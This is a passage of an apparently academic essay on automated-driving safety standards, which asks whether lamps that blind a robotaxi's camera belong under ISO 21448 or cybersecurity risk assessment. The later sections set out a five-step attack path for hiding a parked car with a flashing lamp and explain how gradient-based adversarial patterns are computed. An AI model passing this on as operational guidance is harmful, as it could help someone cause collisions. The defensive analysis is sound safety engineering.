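The engineers now know that failing to brake would be serious, and they have to find out what could cause it. ISO supplies a list of scenario factors to start from, but it includes only those that somebody has thought of. In *Discovery of Perception Performance Limiting Triggering Conditions in Automated Driving*, Adee, Gansch and colleagues (2023) developed a way to search for conditions that nobody has listed.

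Their method identifies surprising scenes in recorded drives. Experts first draw a diagram of what they already believe, with arrows from conditions such as occlusion and reflection to missed objects. (Statisticians call such a diagram, together with its probabilities, a Bayesian network.) The researchers use part of the recordings to calculate those probabilities, for example how often a lidar system misses an object that is largely hidden behind something else. They then compare what happened to each object in the rest of the recordings with what the diagram predicts. They count an outcome as surprising if it ranks among the rarest 5%, and they pick out any scene in which more than 5% of the outcomes are surprising.

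Experts examine only those scenes. For each one, they either name a condition missing from the diagram or attribute the surprise to chance. They add any new condition to the diagram, recalculate the probabilities and repeat the search. If fewer scenes are now surprising, the new condition probably helps explain the misses. The same search on camera data might pick out a night scene in which the detector missed a car in plain view, and an expert looking at the picture would see the beacon next to the car.

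In the lidar study, the search selected an average of 3.68% of the test scenes, few enough for people to inspect. In a search on missed objects, two experts suggested a new condition for 33 scenes and found none for 29. They accepted traffic density as a condition, which cut the number of surprising scenes by about a quarter. They rejected a condition for whether the other vehicles were parked or moving, because adding it made the diagram worse. They left open whether city driving differed from motorway driving, because the data held 199,645 points from motorways and only 863 from cities. Some of the surprises were mistakes in the labels.

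This kind of search cannot find a condition that never occurs in the recordings. That is a problem for beacons because of the gap that Feldman and colleagues found in driving data. Adee and colleagues also concede that their method gives no argument that its list is complete.

Expósito Jiménez, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Triggering Conditions Analysis and Use Case for Validation of ADAS/ADS Functions*, work in the other direction, from a list to the vehicle. They take a very simple scenario, in which a robot vehicle drives towards a fixed object in clear weather, and add one condition at a time from a graded list that runs, for instance, from light to heavy snow. Engineers discuss what each condition does to the sensors, the software and the brakes, and enter the result in an analysis sheet. For the police car, a row of such a sheet might contain these invented entries:

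| Column | Entry |
|---|---|
| Triggering condition | Flashing emergency lights beside a stationary vehicle, in darkness |
| Cause | Flare lowers the detector's score, and the tracker does not confirm the object |
| Consequence | Collision, because the vehicle does not brake |
| Severity and exposure | S3; regular in city traffic |
| Intended reaction | Detect the vehicle and stop at least 5 m short of it |
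| Does the behaviour deviate? | Yes |
| Measure | Confirm stationary objects by radar; retrain the detector |

Adding one condition at a time makes the cause easy to identify, but it could miss this hazard. In the PaniCar recordings, the beacon had little effect in bright daylight, and the scores stayed fairly steady in darkness without the beacon. An engineer who tested each condition alone might rule out both. Expósito Jiménez and colleagues present using a single condition as a simplification for the first round, so later rounds would need to test combinations.

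Newer work uses AI to propose the scenarios. In *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (2026), a file describes each rare scenario so that a simulator can rebuild it, and the file and the measured results together become evidence that the condition was tested. The scenarios are arrangements of objects in space, such as clutter or a narrow passage. This approach suits a pedestrian behind a van better than it suits flare, which would need an accurate simulation of how light behaves in the lens.

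The engineers then estimate how likely each listed condition is to lead to harm and compare the risk with the acceptance criterion. In the police-car case, they would almost certainly decide that the function needs changing.

### Changing the vehicle or where it drives

ISO groups the possible changes into improving the system, restricting the function, handing control to a person and dealing with misuse. *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* (2026) works through such choices for a lidar detector. It starts from a performance target for the detector and a confidence threshold chosen under other conditions. The threshold can stay if the detector still meets the target under the new triggering condition and enough of the cars in the data reach the planner to meet a second target, on missed objects. If the detector does not meet the first target, the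 supplier can look for one threshold that works in several conditions, or choose a separate threshold for the new condition if the vehicle has a signal that indicates when it is present. The vehicle manufacturer can restrict the ODD or the function, or add a safeguard in tracking, fusion or planning. If there are too few data to decide, the only remedy is to record more.

For police lights, the signal could come from software that recognises a beacon. The vehicle could then lower its detection threshold while the beacon is in view, though this would cause more false braking. Excluding emergency lights from the ODD would mean ending the trip whenever a police car appeared. Handing over to a human is impossible in an empty robotaxi, and Fu and colleagues warn that even a driver in the seat may have too little time to take over. Driving slowly past any beacon looks more practical. An engineer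 might write, "Confirm stationary objects by radar. Add night scenes with emergency lights to the training data. Limit speed to 20 km/h while a beacon is in view."

The changed specification then goes through the process again from the start, because a fix can introduce new hazards. For example, a robotaxi that slows to 20 km/h when it detects a distant blue light may surprise the driver behind it.

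### Testing, release and monitoring

Before testing, the engineers need to translate the acceptance criterion into a result that a test can check. ISO calls this a validation target, a value that supports the argument that the vehicle meets the criterion. For a criterion about the risk that people on the road will face, a target might be "no failure to brake for a stationary vehicle in so many hours of driving", and one criterion may need several targets. A vehicle could pass because no police car appeared on its route, so Betschinske and colleagues stress that the manufacturer must justify the choice of routes as well as the distance.

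In tests of known scenarios, engineers can set up a parked car and a police light on a closed track and vary the flash pattern, distance and darkness. *Safety of the Intended Functionality Concept Integration into a Validation Tool Suite* (2023) describes comparing each result with a run in which the potential triggering condition is absent. The comparison confirms whether the condition is a triggering condition and shows at what strength it starts to matter. In an invented example, a line in the test record could read "Pattern 3, full darkness: car confirmed at 24 m (70 m without beacon); stopped 3 m short; required 5 m; fail". The vehicle avoided a collision but stopped closer to the parked car than required, so it goes back for modification.

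The manufacturer has to search for the unknown scenarios. ISO recommends exploring real traffic and testing a fleet over long periods. Test vehicles will then pass emergency lights in different combinations of light pattern, rain and traffic, and may fail to detect a car for a reason nobody had considered. The engineer logs the event, someone works out the triggering condition, and the scenario becomes a known one.

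*On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* quotes two of the standard's requirements for release: that the remaining risk be lower than the acceptance criteria, and that no known scenario lead to an unreasonable risk for specific road users. The second matters a great deal to the police officer, because collisions beside police cars could be so rare that they hardly change the total per kilometre, yet the few people who work at the roadside at night would bear nearly all of them. A reviewer who found the beacon problem unsolved should therefore refuse to recommend release, even if the robotaxi crashed less often overall than human drivers. If the tests went well, the reviewer would cite the specification, the analysis sheets and the test results in the recommendation, and explain why together they support release.

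Field monitoring, which ISO added in the 2022 edition, covers changes after release. For example, a police force may buy light bars with a pattern that is new to the detector. If vehicles in service begin to brake late near them, the manufacturer must evaluate and resolve the problem, perhaps with new training data or a temporary speed limit.

### The shopkeeper's sign

Suppose one of those late-braking reports comes from a street with no police car. An engineer looks at the recording and finds a delivery van parked outside a shop with a strobing sign.

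The sign goes through the same activities. The hazardous behaviour is already in the records, with its severity and acceptance criterion, and the weakness with flare is the same. The engineers add a row to the analysis sheet for "strobing advertisement beside a stationary vehicle, in darkness". The measure may have to change, since software that recognises blue beacons may not react to a white sign, and the speed limit that protected the police officer would then not protect the van. Because the sign stays in one place, the engineers can mark it on the map and slow the vehicle down there, or route around the street until they have a better detector.

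The shopkeeper bought the sign without thinking about automated vehicles, and his role does not change the SOTIF analysis. He is not using the robotaxi, so he is not misusing it, but ISO also lists the impact of a vehicle's surroundings among the causes of hazards that the standard covers. ISO's definition of a scenario includes the actions of people in it. Switching on a sign is such an action, and it can set off the failure whether the person was careful, careless or unaware. The engineer needs to know how bright the sign is, how it flashes and how often vehicles meet similar signs.

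### The person behind the light

None of these activities requires anyone to consider who might want the vehicle to fail to detect the parked car. In the analysis sheet, the "cause" column records the flare, and the "exposure" column records how common the condition is in traffic. These entries are adequate for police cars and shop signs, but someone who sets up a lamp to attack the robotaxi can also wait for a very dark night and a van blocking the next lane.

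The difference grows after the manufacturer fixes a problem. Suppose retraining makes the detector reliable under every flash pattern the police use. The shopkeeper won't respond by buying a different sign, but someone who wants a collision can try other patterns until one works, or switch from flashing lamps to infrared. A good engineer might search for the worst possible pattern during testing, but the vehicle can meet its validation target in ordinary traffic without that search, and the sheet has no column for what an attacker would try next.

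## Whether intent takes a hazard out of SOTIF

The scope clause of ISO 21448 excludes cybersecurity threats and deliberate actions that clearly violate the system's intended use. Either exclusion might cover the person with the lamp. If one does, a manufacturer can argue that its SOTIF engineers need not include attackers in their analysis, and perhaps that they need not deal with the lamp at all. ISO has already changed this wording once and is revising the standard again.

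### The wording in 2019 and 2022

ISO first published its SOTIF guidance in 2019 as a publicly available specification, which is less formal than a full standard. It has since withdrawn that specification. The scope clause excluded feature abuse but did not mention cybersecurity. In the introduction, ISO accepted that security risks can lead to hazardous behaviour that needs to be addressed, but left security to other documents. The full standard of 2022 moved this point about security into the scope clause and changed the meaning of feature abuse.

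| | 2019 specification | 2022 standard |
|---|---|---|
| Security | Set aside in the introduction | "Cybersecurity threats" excluded in the scope clause |
| Feature abuse | "Intentional alteration to the system operation" | "Deliberate actions that clearly violate the system's intended use" |
| What misuse does not include | Deliberate alterations to the system | Deliberate alterations, and use "with the intention to cause harm" |

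The 2019 wording suggests tampering. A driver who hangs a weight on the steering wheel so that the vehicle detects hands has altered how the system operates. Under the 2022 wording, a deliberate action of the wrong kind is enough, even if it doesn't alter the system's operation. The 2022 version also added the note about intention to cause harm, which is the only place in the standard's definitions where a person's purpose matters.

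Both editions of ISO 21448 open with a table that matches causes of hazard to standards. In the 2022 version, ISO assigns an "attack exploiting vehicle security vulnerabilities" to ISO/SAE 21434. It assigns foreseeable misuse by other road participants and the impact of the vehicle's surroundings to ISO 21448, although other standards share both rows. The lamp on the pavement could fall under either attacks or surroundings. ISO presents the table as an illustration, so it cannot override the scope clause.

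The next edition may not settle the question either. ISO registered the revision on 14 October 2025, and it reached the working-draft stage on 3 July 2026. The scope ISO lists for the draft repeats both exclusions word for word. This is weak evidence about the final text, because a committee can easily carry an old scope into a new project before discussing any changes.

### The argument for exclusion

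The argument for putting the lamp outside SOTIF is that SOTIF excludes cybersecurity threats, and a lamp that someone places to make a vehicle fail is a cybersecurity threat.

Some engineers already work on this basis. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), a safety case for software that detects pedestrians for an emergency braking system, leaves out security because SOTIF "explicitly excludes antagonistic attacks". In *Can Autonomous Vehicles Keep Their Cool?*, Aaryan and Zhou (2026) recommend a similar division for thermal cameras, which record heat instead of reflected light. Some attackers in their survey need only to be near the sensor or have a line of sight to it, with no access to the vehicle's computers. One attack used a $5 board of light bulbs, which cut a detector's average precision on pedestrians by 34.5% in recorded thermal video. Aaryan and Zhou assign such deliberate manipulation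 to cybersecurity risk assessment, although the bulbs never touch the vehicle's electronics. They do not claim that the standards already state this division explicitly.

The scope clause explicitly excludes cybersecurity threats, so the argument depends on whether the lamp is one. ISO 21448 defines 34 terms, but not "cybersecurity threat". ISO/SAE 21434 is the obvious place to look for a meaning. According to the personal website Vicky's Page, which reproduces the definition, it defines cybersecurity as a condition in which assets are sufficiently protected against threat scenarios to the items of road vehicles, their functions and their electrical or electronic components. An item is roughly the set of components that performs a function of the vehicle.

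This definition fits the lamp quite well because it includes functions as well as components. Braking for a parked car is a function, and a lamp that prevents it threatens that function even if nobody tampers with the wiring. ISO also applies the standard to electrical and electronic systems "including their components and interfaces". A camera is a component, and its lens might count as an interface, though engineers more often use that word for data ports and radio links.

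The definition of cyber security in UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025), which sets cybersecurity conditions for vehicle approval, is harder to apply. It means that vehicles and their functions are protected from "cyber threats to electrical or electronic components". Functions are among the things to protect, but the threat has to be a cyber threat to components. UNECE defines a threat as a potential cause of an unwanted incident that may result in harm, which is broad enough to include fog, but its definitions do not explain "cyber".

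On a narrow reading, the lamp does not threaten any component, because it leaves the camera chip undamaged and the chip records the flare correctly. A laser that burned the chip would be a threat. On a wider reading, feeding a component an input that makes its output misleading also counts as threatening it. The wider reading seems more sensible, because a forged radio message also leaves the receiver undamaged, and hardly anyone would deny that it is a cyber threat. A defender of the narrow reading could still reply that a forged message is data with a false sender, whereas the lamp sends no data and does not imitate another source.

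Shimizu, Suzuki and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluation Framework for Performance Limitation of Autonomous Systems under Sensor Attack*, also see a gap on the security side. They write that ISO/SAE 21434 deals with managing security risk during development but not with specific threats such as sensor attacks, and they conclude that neither standard yet addresses safety under such attacks. That conclusion goes a little too far, because a standard for managing risk can cover attacks it does not name, including those that use a lamp. But a manufacturer has to decide for itself to put the lamp on the list of threats.

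So the exclusion argument has good support in ISO/SAE 21434 and uncertain support in Regulation No. 155. A manufacturer that leaves the lamp out of the SOTIF file because it is a cybersecurity threat should at least include it in the security file.

### Feature abuse by a stranger

The term "feature abuse" fits the lamp less well. "Intended use" suggests that somebody is using the system, like the driver with the weight on the steering wheel. A stranger on the pavement is not using the robotaxi and has not bought it or agreed to any instructions.

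However, ISO's exclusion refers to "actions" without limiting them to those of users, and the table of causes allows for misuse by other road participants. For example, a pedestrian who repeatedly steps off the kerb because robotaxis always stop is using the braking function in a way the manufacturer did not intend. If other road participants can misuse a system in this way, they can presumably abuse it too.

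But the pedestrian makes the vehicle's braking function work, though at an inconvenient moment, while the lamp stops it from working. It is a stretch to call that a use of the function, so an engineer who wants to exclude the lamp would do better to rely on the words "cybersecurity threats".

The note that misuse does not include use intended to cause harm is also not enough to exclude the lamp from SOTIF, because a triggering condition need not involve misuse. A police officer who switches on a beacon is not misusing anything, but the beacon is still a triggering condition. The lamp could come into SOTIF in the same way, even though the note prevents its use from counting as misuse.

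### The argument for inclusion

The opposing argument is that the hazard falls within SOTIF because it results from a functional insufficiency, the weakness of the vehicle's detector with flashing light. The condition that activates this weakness is part of the scenario, such as a bright light in the dark, and ISO's definitions apply regardless of why the light is there.

ISO's definition of a scenario mentions "goals and values", which a note explains are parameters of the intended functionality. Its example of a goal is staying between the lane markings. The goals therefore belong to the function under analysis and are not a bystander's motives.

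*Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), which classifies sensor problems by root cause, gives this argument some indirect support. Broken hardware and crashed software go mainly to ISO 26262. Environmental problems, such as reflections or airborne particles that scatter light, go to SOTIF as performance limits that outside conditions expose. The classification does not cover attacks, and a supporter of exclusion could say that the root cause of an attack is the attacker. But it does show that engineers are used to hazards that fall under two standards at once. When a cracked lens lets moisture condense inside, the crack belongs to ISO 26262 and the condensation to SOTIF.

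Motive is also an impractical test of whether an event falls under SOTIF. Suppose a vehicle in service brakes late beside a flashing blue lamp, and the recording does not show who put the lamp there. Under this test, the engineer could not open a case until the police had found that person and established the motive. If they never did, the engineer would never know which process applied, even though the detector would have the same weakness either way.

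Shimizu and colleagues have shown that engineers can run attacks through the SOTIF cycle. They worked from the 2019 specification, although they noted that it left security out of scope. They chose it because "performance limitation", its term for a weakness such as the detector's, suits the question of how a vehicle behaves when someone interferes with its sensors.

Their example is a car with automatic emergency braking that uses radar, cameras and lidar. They began with an ordinary safety analysis, which looks for hazards that can arise even when no part has failed. It produced 15 hazard scenarios, such as the car not braking because of a sensor problem. They then collected published sensor attacks, sorted them into 11 types by effect, and added them as possible causes of the hazards. This gave 102 attack scenarios, such as a printed pattern that keeps the camera from detecting a pedestrian.

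They built a simulator to evaluate the scenarios. Their reported examples use radar jamming instead of light. A pedestrian steps out from behind parked vehicles in front of a car travelling at 25 km/h while a jammer interferes with the radar. With radar alone, the car detected the pedestrian only when it had almost reached him, and hit him. When the car also used camera detections, it stopped. They also compared two tracker settings. Confirming an object after two detections in two sensing periods led to fewer crashes than requiring nine detections in twelve periods, but it sometimes made the car brake too soon.

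The method works for finding out how an attack affects a vehicle and which design copes better. This does not mean that ISO 21448 requires anyone to use it for attacks, and Shimizu and colleagues do not claim that it does. They also kept the simulated jamming method the same when they changed the tracker, whereas a real attacker might change it.

### The express exclusion

The obvious objection to including the lamp in SOTIF is that an express exclusion overrides a general definition. An exclusion has a purpose only if it removes something the definition would otherwise cover. So showing that the lamp fits the definition is not enough, because ISO may have written the exclusion for this sort of case.

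This is a good objection, but it doesn't settle how much the exclusion removes. ISO excludes cybersecurity threats. In Regulation No. 155, UNECE distinguishes a threat from a vulnerability, which is a weakness that one or more threats can exploit. In those terms, the lamp in an attacker's hands is a threat and the detector's trouble with flare is a vulnerability. Excluding the threat from SOTIF does not exclude the vulnerability.

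The weak point of this reply is that it uses a UN definition to interpret ISO 21448, which contains no instruction to do so. But the alternative reading has the odd result that publishing an attack would reduce the manufacturer's safety duties. If the exclusion removed every weakness that an attacker could exploit, it would also remove the detector's weakness with police beacons, now that Feldman and colleagues have publicly explained how to exploit it.

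### Patterns that never arise by chance

Another objection is that no vehicle in ordinary traffic encounters patterns computed to fool a neural network, so it is hard to see how a process built around ordinary traffic could address them.

Yan and Yin (2025), in *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving*, review a decade of research on such inputs and set out how an attacker finds them. In the simplest method, the attacker starts with an image *x* and allows each pixel to change by at most a small amount ε. Let *g*(*x*) measure the attacker's success, for instance how far the score for the parked car has fallen. The gradient ∇*g*(*x*) gives, for every pixel, the direction of change that helps the attacker. The attacker then moves every pixel by the full amount in that direction:

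*x*′ = *x* + ε · sign(∇*g*(*x*))

An invented example shows how different this is from bad luck. Suppose the parked car covers 10,000 pixels, and moving any one of them by ε in the harmful direction lowers its score by 0.00005. If the effects simply add up, the attacker lowers the score by 10,000 × 0.00005 = 0.5. A score of 0.93 would drop to 0.43, below the threshold of 0.50. Random noise of the same strength moves about half the pixels in the harmful direction and half in the helpful one, so most of the effects cancel out and the score typically changes by √10,000 × 0.00005 = 0.005. The attacker's effect is a hundred times as large, although the attacker changes no pixel by more than the noise does.

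A person who casts light onto a street sign cannot control each pixel separately, so projected patterns are cruder than pixel-by-pixel changes to an image. But Zimmer and colleagues also used a search to find the infrared patterns they cast onto signs, and a test fleet could drive for years without encountering one.

The objection doesn't put the weakness outside ISO's definition, because a pattern on a sign is a specific condition of a scenario and the classifier's response to it contributes to hazardous behaviour. But the objection does show that calling the weakness a SOTIF matter may achieve very little. Engineers would have to put the pattern's likelihood of causing harm in ordinary traffic at practically zero, and a risk that low meets any acceptance criterion.

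Yan and Yin nevertheless want SOTIF engineers to take an interest in research on adversarial examples. They say it usually belongs to cybersecurity, but they connect it to three recognised difficulties in SOTIF: rare scenarios, complex and varied systems, and AI that is hard to explain and uncertain in its outputs. On rare scenarios, they point out that malicious signs and obstacles are part of the environment vehicles drive in. On complexity, they note that very large networks can resist attacks better but that vehicles need lightweight ones. They also cite studies that relate uncertainty to robustness, though none of these studies covers driving.

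These connections show that the two fields study some of the same weaknesses, but not that attacks are within the scope of ISO 21448. Yan and Yin do not discuss the exclusion when they draw these connections. The point about malicious signs comes closest to showing that attacks are in scope, but the two sides disagree about precisely this question of whether SOTIF covers everything in the environment, including what an attacker has put there.

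Yan and Yin's more useful proposal is to imitate bad weather and sensor failures in tests by using attackers' computed patterns that work on many different images. If a detector misses the parked car under such a pattern, engineers could look for an ordinary condition that disturbs it in a similar way. If they find one, the test has uncovered a normal SOTIF problem; otherwise, the weakness is one that only an attacker can reach. Yan and Yin offer this as a direction for research and do not report trying it on a vehicle.

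### Five lights

The two arguments agree about some lights and disagree about others. The table gives the answer that each would produce.

| Light | Purpose of the person behind it | Could the same image occur without that purpose? | Exclusion argument | Inclusion argument |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Police light | To warn traffic | It does every night | Inside SOTIF | Inside SOTIF |
| Careless strobe | To attract customers | Yes | Inside | Inside |
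| Prankster's torch | To see the vehicle react | Yes, or something close | Unclear | Inside |
| Imitated police light | To cause a collision | Yes, exactly | Outside | Inside |
| Invisible optimised pattern | To make the vehicle misread a sign | No | Outside | Inside, with almost no risk to count |

Nobody disputes that the police light falls within SOTIF. The shopkeeper's strobe is nearly as clear a case, although he switched it on deliberately, so a deliberate act is not enough to take a light out of SOTIF. Suppose the manufacturer tells him that its vehicles fail to detect parked cars beside his sign, and he leaves it on because it brings in customers. The case stays inside SOTIF, although a court might judge him differently, because he knows about the danger but doesn't want a vehicle to fail, and his sign still doesn't violate the intended use of anything.

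The prankster is the hardest case to classify from the wording alone. A teenager shines a torch into a robotaxi's camera to see whether it will stop. She doesn't want to hurt anyone, so the note about intention to cause harm does not apply. The table of causes includes misuse by other road participants, and a manufacturer can easily predict that teenagers will do this, which suggests SOTIF. But her action is deliberate, and an engineer could call it a clear violation of how people are supposed to treat a robotaxi, which suggests feature abuse. She might also count as a threat under Regulation No. 155, since UNECE's definition of a threat does not require malice.

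It makes sense to treat the glare from her torch as a SOTIF matter because it resembles the glare from a cyclist's headlamp and, if pranks are common, the manufacturer can estimate from its fleet how often they happen. That estimate becomes less useful if someone posts a video explaining how to aim the torch and thousands of people copy it.

The arguments conflict most directly over the imitated police light. An attacker buys the same model of lamp that the local police use, sets it to the same pattern and places it beside a parked car. The camera receives the same light as it would from a police car. If the manufacturer has already retrained the detector to cope with that lamp, the vehicle stops for the imitation too. If it hasn't, the weakness was in the SOTIF file before the attacker bought the lamp, and the attack is no reason to remove it. But the file doesn't cover where, when or how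 often he will set up his lamp.

The argument for excluding deliberately induced hazards from SOTIF is strongest for the invisible pattern. SOTIF engineers can still record that the camera has no infrared filter and test whether ordinary infrared sources on the road disturb it. If those sources cause no trouble, the engineers have little reason under SOTIF to go further. Almost all the work on the pattern then falls to the security engineers, who have to assess whether someone could compute it, carry a projector to the sign and make the attack work on a moving vehicle.

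### The weakness and the attacker's choice

Much of the disagreement comes from treating two claims as one. The first, that the detector's weakness belongs to SOTIF, is well founded because the weakness fits ISO's definition of a functional insufficiency and the exclusion of cybersecurity threats need not remove it. The second, that SOTIF also covers an attacker's choice of when and how to exploit the weakness, is not well founded. ISO explicitly excludes such threats, and the SOTIF activities would not reveal the attacker's choice even without the exclusion.

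ISO does not state this division, but Aaryan and Zhou come close to it, since they still use SOTIF to guide the validation of perception insufficiencies.

In practice, the division stops a manufacturer from using either process to avoid the other. Suppose a tester finds that one flash pattern hides a parked car, and a manager proposes to call it an attack and close the SOTIF case because no police force in the country uses that pattern. The case should stay open until the engineers have checked whether a road-works lamp, tow truck or shop sign could produce something similar. Suppose instead that the vehicle has passed every SOTIF test with police lights, and the manager wants to tell a regulator that it is safe from people who imitate those lights. The tests support the claim that the vehicle detects cars beside police lights in the conditions tested, but not any claim about a person who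 has tried 50 other patterns and chosen the most effective one.

Security defences can also create SOTIF hazards. Aaryan and Zhou include the performance limits that a defence creates in SOTIF validation. For example, a manufacturer might fit an infrared filter to keep the camera from detecting invisible patterns cast onto signs. If the filter also makes lane markings too faint for the camera and the vehicle drifts out of its lane on a dark road, the filter has introduced a new functional insufficiency, which SOTIF engineers must address even though nobody attacked the vehicle.

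## What automotive cybersecurity engineering does with an attack through the environment

Security engineers analyse an attacker's choices using the threat analysis and risk assessment (TARA) in ISO/SAE 21434. They imagine people who want the vehicle to fail, work out what those people could do, and rate how hard it would be. The standard sets out the steps and the results they must produce, but leaves the detailed method to each company. An engineer can apply every step to the lamp on the pavement, although some of the steps fit it badly.

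### From the item to the attack path

A TARA begins with the item, the set of components that perform one vehicle function. On the dark street, that function is braking for obstacles, and the item contains the camera, the computer that runs the detector, tracker and planner, and the brakes. *Integrating of Attack Patterns and Threat Modeling to Support Security Analysis* (Marques, Villela and colleagues, 2026) explains that engineers also write down their assumptions about the item's surroundings. An assumption such as "nobody interferes with the lighting" would exclude the lamp from the analysis from the start.

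The engineers then list the assets, meaning objects that have value or contribute to it. Each asset has cybersecurity properties worth protecting, usually confidentiality, integrity or availability. Here the asset is the camera system's list of detected objects, and the property is its integrity. The list is a better choice than the raw image because a list without the parked car is plainly wrong, whereas a colleague can object that the camera recorded the flare accurately and that the image's integrity is therefore intact. *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* (Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner, 2026) presents a TARA of camera perception that treats sensor data, the network's behaviour and the perception outputs as separate assets.

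A damage scenario is an adverse consequence that involves the vehicle or one of its functions and affects a road user. An example is "At night, the robotaxi hits a parked car at 50 km/h and injures its passengers and a person behind the car". Engineers rate its impact as negligible, moderate, major or severe in four categories: safety, financial, operational and privacy. This collision would be severe for safety and negligible for privacy. Breier and Hou (2026), in *Automotive Hardware Attacks*, stress that the rating depends on the consequence, not on the technique's sophistication. The lamp therefore gets the same impact rating as a hacked brake controller that causes the same crash.

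A threat scenario describes what could cause the loss of a cybersecurity property and so lead to the damage. For the lamp, it could be "A person places a flashing light near a parked car so that the object list omits the car". Many engineers look for threats with STRIDE, a Microsoft checklist that covers spoofing, tampering, repudiation, information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. In the version that Marques and colleagues reproduce, tampering means modifying something "on disk, network, memory, or elsewhere". The lamp fits only under "elsewhere", so an engineer working through the checklist quickly could miss it.

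An attack path is the set of deliberate actions that realises the threat scenario. For the lamp, it might run like this:

1. Read the published research and buy a lamp with a suitable flash pattern.
2. Film a parked car beside the lamp and run a public detector on the film.
3. Find a street on the robotaxi's route where parked cars stick out into the lane, and leave the lamp there.
4. Switch it on after dark as the robotaxi approaches.
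5. Light enters the lens, flare lowers the car's score, and the planner never receives the car.

The last step exploits a vulnerability, which is an exploitable weakness. ISO defines a weakness as a "defect or characteristic" that can lead to undesirable behaviour, so a weakness need not be a defect. ISO's first example is a missing requirement or specification. The missing requirement for night scenes with emergency lights, which SOTIF engineers would call an insufficiency of specification, could therefore also appear in the security file.

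### Rating feasibility and risk

Attack feasibility is the ease of carrying out an attack path, and engineers rate it as high, medium, low or very low. ISO gives three example approaches in an annex. The most detailed one comes from a standard for evaluating the security of IT products. It measures attack potential, the effort an attack demands, by adding up points for five factors. Breier and Hou reproduce the example values:

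| Factor | Levels and points |
|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Up to 1 day 0; 1 week 1; 1 month 4; 6 months 17; longer 19 |
| Specialist expertise | Layman 0; proficient 3; expert 6; multiple experts 8 |
| Knowledge of the item | Public 0; restricted 3; confidential 7; strictly confidential 11 |
| Window of opportunity | Unlimited 0; easy 1; moderate 4; difficult 10 |
| Equipment | Standard 0; specialised 4; bespoke 7; multiple bespoke 9 |

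Harder attacks score more points. Attack feasibility is high for a total of up to 13 points, medium for 14 to 19, low for 20 to 24, and very low for 25 or more.

The ratings below are illustrative. The first attacker has to discover that flashing lights hide cars and then find an effective pattern, while the follower copies a published result.

| Factor | First attacker | Follower |
|---|---|---|
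| Elapsed time | Up to 6 months: 17 | Up to 1 week: 1 |
| Specialist expertise | Expert: 6 | Layman: 0 |
| Knowledge of the item | Public: 0 | Public: 0 |
| Window of opportunity | Moderate: 4 | Moderate: 4 |
| Equipment | Standard: 0 | Standard: 0 |
| Total | 27, very low | 5, high |

Knowledge and equipment score zero because PaniCar used lamps from online shops and detectors that anyone can download. The window of opportunity is rated moderate because anyone may stand on a pavement, but the attacker also needs darkness, a badly parked car and a passing robotaxi. The follower's rating assumes that a published pattern works on this manufacturer's detector. Nobody has publicly shown that this works on a robotaxi, but the manufacturer can test it.

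Engineers combine impact and feasibility into a risk value from 1 to 5. *Automating Function-Level TARA for Automotive Full-Lifecycle Security* (2025) describes the standard's example, which assigns 5 to the highest impact with high feasibility and lower values as either rating falls. For a severe impact, the risk value is 2 for the first attacker's path and 5 for the follower's. When several paths lead to the same threat scenario, ISO's example uses the most feasible one, so the lamp's risk value rises to 5 once the research is public.

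The company then decides whether to avoid, reduce, share or retain the risk. It could avoid the risk by not driving at night, reduce it by confirming stationary objects with radar, or share it through insurance. If it retains the risk because it assumes that nobody will bother to set up such a lamp, it records that reason as a cybersecurity claim, which it may need to monitor.

To reduce the risk, the engineers write a cybersecurity goal, a concept-level requirement tied to one or more threat scenarios. It might read "The vehicle shall brake for a stationary vehicle in its lane even if a person has placed a flashing light beside it". They derive more detailed requirements from the goal and choose controls, ISO's term for measures that modify the risk. The cybersecurity case is the argument, with evidence, that the remaining risks are not unreasonable.

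It is tempting to dismiss the lamp on the ground that someone who wants a crash could just drop a brick from a bridge. Breier and Hou offer a test for arguments of this kind, though they devised it for attacks on a vehicle's electronic units. One path dominates another if it can cause all the same damage scenarios and demands no more of the attacker on any of the five factors. In symbols, if C(P) is the set of damage scenarios that path P can cause and v(P) is its list of five factor levels, then P′ dominates P when

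C(P′) ⊇ C(P) and v(P′) ≤ v(P) in every factor.

A dominated path can't raise the risk while the easier path remains. If the manufacturer can't do anything about the easier path, the engineers can therefore justify not demanding special evidence about the harder one.

Dropping a brick on a car takes no research or skill. If the damage scenario is a single crash and there is a convenient bridge, the brick may well be the easier way to cause it than the lamp. But one brick can't make every robotaxi of this type fail to brake on that street until someone finds the lamp. If that is the damage scenario, the brick is no reason to dismiss the lamp. Whether engineers have to take the lamp seriously therefore depends largely on how they word the damage scenario.

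### Nothing to authenticate

Marques and colleagues use ISO's worked example of an attack on a car's headlamps as their case study. The attacker gets into the car's electronics over Bluetooth and forges the signal that controls the headlamps. The lamps go out while the car is travelling at medium speed at night, and the car hits a narrow, fixed object such as a tree.

This crash is much like the one on the dark street, but the engineers can stop it at more points. They could secure the Bluetooth connection, have the gateway between the car's networks block suspicious messages, or make the headlamp switch use cryptography to verify who sent a command.

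None of these measures helps against the lamp on the pavement. Authentication would correctly confirm that the picture came from the vehicle's own camera. Encryption would protect the picture, including the flare, on its way to the computer. Software that checks the vehicle's network for forged messages would find none. That leaves measures such as better training data, a second kind of sensor or a lower speed, all of which SOTIF engineers might also choose for the police car.

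Even the headlamp system might be open to attack through its camera. The system dips the main beam when the camera detects an approaching vehicle, and one of the damage scenarios is that the beam stays dipped. In the example, the attacker causes this by disrupting the data about approaching cars. Someone at the roadside could perhaps produce the same effect by pointing a pair of white lamps at the camera. However, both attacks in the example, as Marques and colleagues present it, start with Bluetooth.

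It is also harder to know when engineers have fixed the weakness. If a gateway forwards forged messages because a programmer forgot a check, adding the check closes that path. Pavlitska and colleagues distinguish limitations of neural networks that come from "nurture", such as poor training data, from those that come from "nature", the way the networks work. They cite research suggesting that vulnerability to crafted inputs may come partly from "nature", which would make it harder to fix.

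The training data lacks night scenes with beacons, so retraining on new pictures should help with the flash patterns they show. But retraining changes the whole detector. A detector that now copes with all 14 of the flash patterns in the PaniCar tests might fail on a fifteenth that it handled before. The engineers could then justify a lower feasibility rating only if an attacker needed considerably more effort to find the fifteenth pattern.

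### Is a lamp a physical attack?

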